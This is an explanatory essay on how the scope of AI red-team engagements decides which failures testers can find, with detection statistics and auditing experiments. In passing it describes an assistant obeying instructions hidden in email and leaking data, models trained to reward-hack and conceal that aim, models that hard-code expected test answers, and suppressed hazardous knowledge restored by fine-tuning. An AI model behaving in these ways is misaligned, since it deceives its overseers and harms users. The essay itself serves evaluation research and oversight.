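# How the Scope of a Red-Team Engagement Decides Which AI Risks Are Found

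## What a red-team engagement is and what its scope fixes

A red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that tries to make a system fail so that its owners can learn about the failures and fix them. The term comes from military exercises and was used in computer security before AI developers adopted it. With a generative AI model, testers enter requests that might draw out harmful content, false advice, private data or dangerous actions, examine the responses, and try again. An engagement is a piece of this work with agreed aims, dates, access and reporting. Two documents usually record the agreement. The statement of work sets the aims, deliverables, duration and limits, and the rules of engagement list what testers may and may not do. The scope is everything that these terms include or exclude.

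Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, divides a red-team exercise into four steps in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024): the firm sets up the team and its objectives; the testers write and enter attack prompts; they analyse which attacks produced harmful output; and the firm acts on the findings and perhaps publishes them. In Ofcom's example, a social media platform wants to add a chatbot likely to attract children, and its red team tests whether the chatbot can be made to produce pornographic content. The testers might discover that deliberate misspellings get past the filter, and the platform would then extend its list of prohibited prompts. Because the objective covers only pornographic content, the testers would not learn how the chatbot answers a child who asks about self-harm.

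Unlike a red-team engagement, a benchmark uses the same questions and scoring method for every model, so that anyone can compare one model with another. Red teamers give up that comparability, as Ofcom concedes, but they can pursue a weakness once they notice it. In practice the two methods overlap. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and related tools, and some of them work much like benchmarks. Garak, a tool from the chip company NVIDIA, runs a ready-made collection of prompts centred on prompt injection, in which an attacker uses abnormal text to make a model disregard its earlier instructions.

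Organizations also define "red teaming" differently. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI uses the term only for stress tests of particular safeguards and has other names for independent capability tests and for probing by subject experts. CSET and Ofcom use it for any search for flaws in which the testers adapt as they go.

Internal red teams work for the developer, while an external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the developer's model. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, its members' internal teams assess a model's capabilities first and then its safeguards, and outsiders confirm the results or add expertise. Insiders have the training records, the unreleased models and colleagues they can ask. They also share their employer's assumptions, which is why OpenAI describes outside assessment as a protection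 against self-confirmation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. An external team starts without many of the developer's blind spots but also lacks most of its knowledge, and the scope determines how much of that knowledge the team gets. The public usually learns the results from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks.

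### Six terms and what each can hide

The target may be the bare model, the product with its tools, or the developer's own internal use of the model. CSET describes an office assistant with access to email that follows instructions hidden in an incoming message and sends company data to an attacker. A tester who has only the bare model in a chat window cannot observe this failure, because there is no mailbox. In May 2026 OpenAI said that the setup around a model, its "harness", changes how the system uses tools and recovers from mistakes. Singapore's AI safety institute advises evaluators to access a system the way its end users would. Even a faithful copy of the product does not show what happens at the developer before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the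 final version could not have caught that year's Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The next part of the scope is the threat model, which describes who or what might cause harm, by which route, and with what means. It determines which tests are allowed and what counts as a harmful result. CSET compares the choice to hiring burglars to test a bank. If the bank fears cat burglars, it gives its red team lockpicks and rope, but if it fears people who might talk their way in, it Provides personnel files instead, since lockpicks would only arouse suspicion. Similarly, testing whether malicious outsiders can extract data from the office assistant shows little about whether the assistant might destroy the company's infrastructure on its own while working for a well-meaning employee. It therefore matters who writes the list of dangers. In September 2026,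 OpenAI itself published four areas and seven principles for its outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

Limits on the methods a red team may use can leave even a grave danger untested. When Ofcom wrote about red teaming in 2024, British law made it a crime to possess or make child sexual abuse material, so a firm risked prosecution if it directly tried to make its image model produce such material. A model able to produce it could therefore pass a careful, lawful exercise.

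A time box is a fixed period after which testing stops, whatever the testers have found. Suppose a model fails only deep into long tasks, and testers need special software to run it through them. A team with one week will use the prompts it already has and miss the failure. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with less than roughly three weeks usually lack the time to design new methods, build such software or re-run failed tests, and often find only the obvious vulnerabilities.

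Access is how much of the system testers can see and change. Black-box testers see only outputs, grey-box testers also see some internals, and white-box testers can see and change everything, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Limited access can hide failures such as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Black-box testers who do not know the trigger may query the model for months without seeing anything unusual.

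Unlike the other five, the terms of publication can hide a failure after someone has found it. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing. The contract's terms were confidential, as were the outputs of any model not yet public on the proposed publication date. If testers found an early version of a model being deceptive and OpenAI trained the behaviour away before release, the finding could remain known only to OpenAI and the testers.

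A false negative is a failure that the test missed. Coverage is the share of possible failures that an engagement had a real chance of finding. The target, threat model, methods, time and access all affect coverage, while the publication terms determine who learns what the testers found.

### A scale for access

Developers and evaluators have used "access" to mean very different arrangements. Charnock and colleagues divide it into three parts: model access, information about the model, and the time frame.

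Their black-box category covers more than ordinary chat access. It can include the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), earlier versions from training, a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the ability to turn safety filters on or off. Grey-box access adds log-probabilities, the odds the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. With these, a tester can estimate the odds of a rare dangerous answer, such as one that appears once in a thousand tries, from far fewer runs than by sampling alone. Grey-box access also adds fine-tuning, further training on data the tester chooses, which can bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts do not. With white-box access, testers can read and alter the model's internal states and train it towards an objective of their own.

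A company can disclose four kinds of information (training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safety measures), each at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive depth. For internal test results, minimal disclosure is a bare assertion, such as OpenAI's statement to the evaluation nonprofit METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Substantial disclosure adds the methods and sample sizes behind the results, and comprehensive disclosure includes full reports and red-teaming transcripts.

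The authors then combine the three parts into access levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: outputs, chain of thought, training checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities, filter responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives, the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt, broad training topics, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | Adds tool configurations, inference settings, methods of internal tests | Adds dataset contents, agent software design, full internal reports and transcripts |
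| Time frame | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

The reasoning behind the access levels is less tidy than the levels themselves. Time barely distinguishes them, since AL1 and AL2 share a minimum of 20 business days, which Charnock and colleagues take from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They describe AL1 testers as short of time to re-run tests or design new ones, yet elsewhere they treat 20 business days as enough time for this. In practice, access had often fallen below the lowest level. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had one week. As of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted the highest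 level, white-box access, on a closed model, and the evidence for its value came from models whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues based the scale on public reports, earlier literature and talks with experts, and they acknowledge that the access companies actually give may differ.

Their most consequential claim is that one kind of access cannot fully replace another. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short schedule, and a short schedule makes a large set of documents less useful because testers lack the time to read them. But a backdoor that is easy to detect with white-box access may remain very hard to detect from outputs, even for a tester who has the whole training dataset and the model's specification.

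### The Transluce pilot, clause by clause

A real example shows how these choices combine. In November 2026 the nonprofit research lab Transluce published the terms of a six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. "Embedded" means Transluce's staff work on site, inside OpenAI's computing environment. The work starts in early December, so the terms are public before the findings.

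Transluce's task is to judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. These evaluations check a model's behaviour after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes it. The work is closer to inspecting a red team than to being one, although Transluce may also run some of its own tools and evaluations on the models. It can reveal blind spots in the developer's own tests that an ordinary outside test would miss, but it does not cover, for example, the security controls on OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists three other organisations with parallel pilots. Critics dispute whether the programme as a whole gives the access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

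The models clause gives Transluce privileged access to "a handful" of models, including at least one internal-only model, and to their raw chains of thought. Transluce can therefore detect deceptive reasoning behind an answer that looks innocent, and can examine a system that no customer has used. It cannot find failures specific to models outside the handful.

Under the evaluations clause, the staff may read *select* post-training evaluations, many transcripts of earlier training and test runs, and the documentation of OpenAI's safety cases, which are its structured arguments that a system is safe. They can find a test that fails to catch deception if it is among those selected. A missing test is harder to identify, because an assessor who sees only some of the tests may be unable to tell whether OpenAI never tests for a danger or does but didn't share the test. On the scale of Charnock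 and colleagues, the pilot's access to the model is black-box, since the published terms mention no fine-tuning, log-probabilities or activations. However, its access to information is well above the minimum, and it allows more than 20 business days.

Transluce can request more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce cannot find risks that only the refused access would reveal. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions, so the public will at least learn of any refusal. This disclosure does not remove the incentive to protect future access. The two parties intend to conduct a broader assessment in early 2027, with details still open. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the standard Transluce will report against, cannot prevent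 the prospect of future access from shaping a current evaluation. AEF-1 is a checklist of minimum conditions for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Bak-Coleman makes the point with an invented story about an evaluator who fears not being invited back. The story illustrates an incentive but does not show that Transluce has softened a finding.

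OpenAI must also approve the individual staff members, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary reasons for screening, but people find what they know how to look for, so vetoing one specialist could remove a kind of failure from the search without changing the written scope. Money has a less direct influence. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace, so the number of tests Transluce can run depends on the company it is assessing. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 personal donations from OpenAI employees made up 6% of its revenue and those from Anthropic employees 32%.

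Transluce keeps editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees the text before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. These redactions may leave a failure in the report but remove the evidence for it, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Transluce can then declare that the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

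Transluce may never publish results about internal-only models. If the internal-only model deceives its users and the released models do not, Transluce will know, and so will the board committee, which receives the complete findings without redactions. The public will read a truthful report about the released models only. Readers will not be able to tell whether silence about the unreleased model means that Transluce found nothing or that it found something serious. This gap is awkward because the case for embedding evaluators rests largely on internal use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that the risks of frontier models depend on how developers use and govern them internally, which tests through external interfaces mostly did not cover.

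### Does scope limit or select?

Scope might affect a red-team engagement's findings in one of two ways. It might limit only how many failures the testers find. With fewer days and shallower access, they would find fewer, but these would still be a representative sample of the system's failures, and more effort under the same terms would eventually uncover the rest. Or scope might determine which kinds of failure can be found at all. Some kinds would then never appear under the given terms, however long the testers worked, and the report would contain only the others.

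A clean report is weak evidence against every kind of failure if scope only limits how much testers can find, and a longer test makes that evidence stronger. But if scope selects which kinds of failure they can find, the same report may be strong evidence about prompt injection and no evidence about sabotage during internal use, however long the same testing continues.

The office assistant without a mailbox and the bar on internal-only results show that scope can select which kinds of failure are found, but not how much of what real engagements miss is due to that selection. The six terms also may not all work the same way. A time box seems mostly to limit how many failures testers find, but a short one also excludes failures that take a month of preparation to provoke. To separate the two effects, researchers have to give comparable testers the same system under different terms and compare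 both the kinds and the number of failures they find.

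## The probability of finding a failure in a limited search

Elementary probability is enough to show how a scope that limits findings differs from one that selects them. Suppose a failure appears with probability p each time a tester makes an attempt of a certain kind, and that the attempts do not affect one another. One attempt misses the failure with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the tester sees the failure at least once is therefore

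1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently triggers a failure with a small probability p, the chance of triggering it at least once is about 63% after 1/p attempts and about 95% after 3/p. A failure that appears on average once in 200 attempts therefore takes about 600 attempts to find with 95% probability.

The value of p depends on both the model and the kind of attempt. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an observed harm rate also depends on the testers' methods, threat model and scoring rule. For example, a stricter judge who counts borderline answers as harmful raises p without any change to the model. The scope can also reduce p to zero, as with the office assistant tested without a mailbox. The probability of finding a failure, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is then zero for every n.

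### Five failures and 600 attempts

An imaginary assistant has five failures. A, B and C occur in single-turn chat, where the tester sends one message and reads one reply. Their rates are 1 in 20, 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000 attempts. D occurs in 1 in 50 attempts, but only in long conversations. E occurs in 1 in 10, but only when the model reads outside documents. The table gives the chance of finding each failure under four plans. The bottom row is the sum of these chances, which equals the average number of different failures a team would find.

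| Failure | 600 single-turn | 1,200 single-turn | 500 single-turn, 100 long | 400 single-turn, 100 long, 100 with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1/20) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| B (1/200) | 0.951 | 0.998 | 0.918 | 0.865 |
| C (1/2,000) | 0.259 | 0.451 | 0.221 | 0.181 |
| D (1/50, long only) | 0 | 0 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| E (1/10, documents only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Expected number found | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

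Doubling the single-turn attempts raises the expected number of failures found from 2.2 to 2.4, mostly because the team becomes more likely to find C. Moving 100 of the original 600 attempts to long conversations instead raises it to 3.0. The team would need about 6,000 attempts to get close to that with single-turn chat alone. More single-turn attempts improve the chance of finding A, B and C, but they cannot reveal D or E, so single-turn attempts alone can never raise the expected number above three.

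For simplicity, the comparison assumes that every attempt uses the same share of the budget. If one long conversation uses as much as ten single messages, the team can run only ten conversations in place of the 100 attempts it gives up, and the expected number is 2.3 instead of 3.0. If a conversation uses as much as 25 messages, the exchange leaves the expected number almost unchanged.

The team also doesn't know the rates beforehand. If long conversations hold no failures, moving 100 attempts to them loses only 0.07 of an expected finding, since the last 100 single-turn attempts were adding little. A chance at D is worth that loss, but only because D is common in long conversations. If D appeared once in 5,000 long conversations, 100 of them would have only a 2% chance of finding it, and the team would do better to stay with single-turn chat.

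### The rising cost of new discoveries

A, B and C are each ten times rarer than the one before, so each takes about ten times as many attempts to find. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, report a similar pattern in real software. Fuzzing is automated testing in which a program, the fuzzer, feeds another program enormous numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. Their data covered more than four years of processor time, from two widely used fuzzers run on almost 300 open-source programs. Within a fixed period, each new vulnerability required an exponential increase in machines, so doubling the computing power added a roughly constant number of new discoveries. Finding the same vulnerabilities again took far less time with more machines. By their calculation, 512 machines would take less than a minute to reach the vulnerabilities that one machine had found in five hours and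 forty minutes.

Böhme and Falk explain this with the detection formula. A fuzzer will almost certainly miss a failure while n is far below 1/p, and almost certainly find it once n is far above 1/p. If failure rates are spread over many orders of magnitude, with a few common failures and many rare ones, each doubling of n lets the fuzzer find roughly the same number of additional failures. This rule does not hold if all failures are equally likely, or if only one is left to find. Böhme and Falk estimated the results for hundreds of machines by rescaling the timings of existing runs and assuming perfect coordination between machines, so a real search would need more machine time.

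A red team's speed at reproducing known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) is therefore poor evidence that it can find new ones. AI failures may not have the same spread of rates as software bugs, and finding out would require measuring how time affects AI testing.

### What a clean result can rule out

If a failure has rate p, the chance that a team misses it in all n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. With any higher rate, n attempts would find the failure at least 95% of the time. A team that sees no failure in n attempts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three.

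Kaur credits the rule to 1983 work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. If a model answers all of them safely, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A service that received 100,000 requests of the same kind could still give about 570 harmful answers.

A search that finds no failures is much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model fails at a given rate with the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, 520 prompts without a failure multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3. If it is 1 in 10,000, a team would need about 46,000 prompts without a failure to multiply the odds by ten.

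These figures apply only to the kind of input the team sampled. Suppose the imaginary assistant had only failures D and E. A team could send it 600 single messages, see nothing wrong, and correctly report with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of such messages cause a failure. Meanwhile, one in ten tasks with outside documents would go wrong. Kaur argues more generally that a clean result on one distribution of inputs places no upper limit on failures under another, unless there is reason to think the two are linked.

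Benchmark prompts can differ a good deal from real user queries. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks match the requests of real attackers, which their designers were trying to imitate.

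Even within the sampled kind of input, 600 prompts may provide much less information than 600 independent attempts. Testers often write many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. If the prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 600 prompts are then equivalent to about 176 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.5% to roughly 1.7%.

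### Estimating what nobody has found

When a team does find failures, the kinds it has seen only once give some indication of how many remain. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats software testing like a survey of species. If an ecologist keeps catching beetles of kinds that appear only once in the collection, there are probably more kinds left to find. The Good–Turing estimator puts the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind of failure at approximately the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of attempts.

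Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library and counted each path through the program as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path, about one in 142,000. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen to one in 1.3 million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, and since any crash would have counted as a new species, this estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) presents this as a general way to interpret a campaign that has found no errors.

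A red team could count kinds of failure instead of paths. Suppose the 600 single-turn attempts on the imaginary assistant produce A 30 times, B three times and C once. Only one kind has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new kind on the next attempt is 1 in 600. The true chance in single-turn chat is zero, because the team has already found all three failures that can occur there, while the chance in long conversations is 1 in 50. Böhme limits all such estimates to the inputs that a fuzzer can generate, and compares the problem to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar.

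Red teams also make far fewer attempts than fuzzers do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a bound, proved by McAllester and Ortiz in 2003, on how far the Good–Turing estimate can be from the true value when samples are independent. For 600 attempts and 95% confidence, the bound is about 21 percentage points either way. The usual error is much smaller, but an estimate of 1 in 600 is clearly not very reliable.

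Capture–recapture, which biologists use to count animals, needs two teams instead of one long record. Suppose the first team finds 20 failures and the second finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The first team therefore found two thirds of the second team's failures. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the failures, the first team found about two thirds of the total, which must then be about 30:

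20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. Chapman's correction for small counts gives 29.5. The two teams together have found 25 different failures, so about five remain to be found. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture–recapture to gaps in the logs of AI agents, using synthetic data. It cites an earlier tool that uses the same method to judge the completeness of AI security audits.

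Now suppose both teams were limited to single-turn chat, and the system has another 30 failures that appear only in long conversations or with outside documents. The teams' lists would be the same, so the estimate would still be five remaining failures, when the true number is 35. The large overlap between the lists shows only that the teams have found most of the failures in single-turn chat.

The estimate can also be too low within the scope if some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose the scope contains 50 failures, and each team finds 80% of the easier half and 20% of the harder half. Each team finds 25, and on average both teams find 17 of the same ones, mostly easy. The estimated total is 25 × 25 ÷ 17, or about 37. Together they have found 33, so about four seem to remain when there are actually 17. Two teams with the same training, tools and prompt collections will overlap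 in this way even if they never communicate.

Giving the teams different scopes does not fix the estimate. If one team tests chat and the other tests documents, they may find no failures in common, and the formula then divides by zero. A client who wants to find more failures has good reason to divide the work this way, but can no longer use the overlap to estimate how many remain.

### When testers learn

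The calculations so far assume that p is the same for every attempt. Skilled testers use each response to choose the next prompt, so p changes as they go. Suppose a tester hunting for failure C makes 300 attempts at the original rate of 1 in 2,000, then notices a promising pattern that raises the rate to 1 in 100 for the remaining 300. The chance of finding C is now 96% instead of 26%. Doubling the number of undirected attempts would have raised it far less.

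Learning also changes what counts as one attempt. In Kaur's analysis, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. If six experts each do this and find nothing, their six trials rule out only a chance of success above about 39% per expert. Treating the 600 prompts as separate trials and applying the rule of three would wrongly put the limit at 0.5% per prompt.

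A single clean trial by a good tester can still be strong evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign exposes a dangerous model 90% of the time and raises a false alarm on an acceptable one 10% of the time. One clean campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, about as much as 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a failure with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But the developer has to know the 90% figure, which means testing the same team on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

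Software research shows that estimates can be wrong when a search learns from its results. The fuzzer in Böhme's experiment kept any input that reached new code and produced variations of that input. About six hours into the run, the number of paths found seemed to level off near 3,000. It then rose sharply, reaching 5,392 by the end of the week. An estimate made just before the rise would have suggested that the search was almost complete. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for non-learning fuzzers substantially underestimate the remaining risk when applied to fuzzers that learn.

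Dependence between findings can instead make the estimate too high. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), one run enters a new region of a program and reaches more than 1,000 new pieces of code at once. The Good–Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Counting the runs that contain something seen only once, rather than the pieces of code, lowers the estimate to 0.03. On real programs, this approach had a fifth of the usual estimator's median error. A red team would have the same problem if it counted every harmful answer from one jailbreak as a separate discovery.

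Estimates of the total number of reachable program elements also tend to be too low, and the reason is still unsettled. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing learning and non-learning fuzzers and testing the estimators on artificial programs whose true totals are known.

The rule of three therefore holds for independent samples from a defined set of inputs, but not for a series of prompts in which each depends on the last. Good–Turing and capture–recapture can show that a search is unfinished, but their estimates of what remains are too fragile to justify calling it complete. The finding that new discoveries take increasing effort is more robust, since it appeared even though both of Böhme and Falk's fuzzers learned from earlier inputs. A person who thinks of an entirely new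 strategy might still avoid that increase for a while. The case for spreading attempts across different kinds of input becomes less certain, because a tester who moves on to long conversations may abandon a promising lead in single-turn chat.

The probability of finding an excluded failure stays zero even when testers learn from earlier tests, because this result does not assume that tests are random or independent. A tester limited to single-turn chat may notice that the model obeys instructions in pasted text and rightly suspect that it would do the same with outside documents. But the tester can confirm failure E only if the client agrees to add documents to the scope.

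## Experiments that vary the tester's access

Researchers test whether access changes what testers find by planting a failure in a model, so that they know what there is to find, and then giving investigators different kinds of access to the model. They call such a model a "model organism", after the species that biologists breed for study.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind with human testers in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model towards reward hacking, trained it again to conceal that aim, and asked four teams to find the aim without telling them what it was. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

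Four teams are too few to show how much access matters, because teams also differ in skill. If a team that can read the weights succeeds and a team limited to chat fails, the first team may have had better investigators. To separate the effect of access from that of skill, researchers would need several teams at each level of access. Each team can take part only once, because people who have learned the answer cannot search for it again.

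### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead of people because it can start afresh any number of times. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to show one of 14 behaviours. Some are obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

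The researchers made four versions of a model for each behaviour, 56 models in total. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and two from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Within each pair, one model was trained more strongly than the other not to reveal the behaviour under questioning.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which used one of 13 sets of tools in each run. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), then listed ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. There were 16 runs for each model with each set of tools, more than 11,000 in total, and the investigator's skill was the same in all of them.

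The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Three of the additional tools were also black-box but gave more control over the text. One forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words ("prefilling"), another makes it write the user's next message, and the third has it continue raw text outside any conversation. Adding any one of these tools left the success rate at about 35%. Sheshadri and colleagues then had a second model write many varied inputs for the same three tools and return all the results. Success rose to 51.6% with prefilling, 53.2% with user messages and 58.0% with text completion. The access was the same with and without this automation, so the gain of roughly 17 to 23 points came from using that access better.

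Five white-box tools read or altered the model's internal states, and none did as well overall as the automated black-box tools. They helped most on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Automated text completion reached 86.6% on the same models. With stronger concealment training, the investigator's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with the white-box tools than with chat alone. One tool, which pushes the model's internal state towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

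The 58% figure depends heavily on how the models learned their behaviour. Automated text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models. Because the groups are of equal size, the overall average implies a success rate of only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. Text completion has a model continue a document, which suited the document-trained models unusually well because they had learned about themselves from documents. On the conversation-trained models with stronger concealment, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. A real red team does not know in advance which group its target resembles.

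### From evidence to a finding

Some tools produced good evidence, but the investigator failed to turn it into a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and trace it to three causes.

The investigator often did not make full use of its tools. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without automation. When it used prefilling, it tended to supply opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

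Other tools misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its limited effort on those. Transcripts from ready-made test scenarios also distracted it, and it did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

Finally, the investigator sometimes had the right clue but failed to use it. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal states into components with readable labels, gave the investigator a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

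The same tool did better on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator exposed the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, which returned labels about AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator asked about AI policy and exposed the bias in 8. Automated prefilling and automated text completion again did better than the autoencoder, succeeding in 15 runs each. The researchers had refined their tools on 12 models, including this one, so it is a favourable case.

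A client who grants access to internal states may therefore gain little from it unless the team also has the time and software to interpret them. A stronger investigator than Haiku might narrow the gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect, and human specialists might use the tools differently.

### When prompting already gives the answer away

White-box tools can look weak just because prompting has already found the failure. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying they knew it. The secret was a word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. Prefilling and user-message sampling uncovered the coded instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. White-box tools also did better than plain conversation in those two cases, but by a smaller margin.

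This is partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so a tester who reads its internal states during the refusal may find no trace of the secret. White-box access shows only what the model is computing at that moment, so the tester still has to ask something that makes the hidden knowledge relevant.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for how much prompting could reveal. They trained 720 small models, each with its own hidden rule for making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. A third of the models explained their rule truthfully, a third gave no explanation, and a third confidently cited factors that played no part in the decision. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

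When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, tools that measure how strongly each factor affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate computation into words, gave no reliable benefit. These methods mostly reflected which factors appeared in the input and their values, whether or not the model's decision depended on them.

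Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what white-box access can add. Let I be the information that a tool's output provides about the model's next answer, beyond what the investigator already has from the earlier answers, the model's explanation and the new input. For an investigator who makes perfect use of everything, the gain in accuracy is at most

√(I/2),

with I measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the conversation already contains everything relevant, I is zero and so is the gain. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer. Real investigators are imperfect, so a tool can also help them by making known facts easier to notice.

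### Capabilities that prompting misses

The case for deeper access is much stronger when testers may change the model as well as read it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They produced or collected 65 versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five kinds of prompting and six kinds of change to the weights or activations.

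The table gives scores on a multiple-choice biology test for the original model and for four of the unlearning methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Before any attempt | Best prompting | Best change to weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
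| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all of the knowledge, but a small amount of further training restored most of it. The method in the last row was more resistant, but the resulting model could barely write fluent text. In the original model, where nothing had suppressed the knowledge, changing the weights or activations did no better than prompting.

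The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompting result on 64 of the 65 versions. It matched or beat the results of private prompting tests from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. The institute's prompts did better on the other five, so even fine-tuning does not guarantee an upper limit on what a prompt might draw out.

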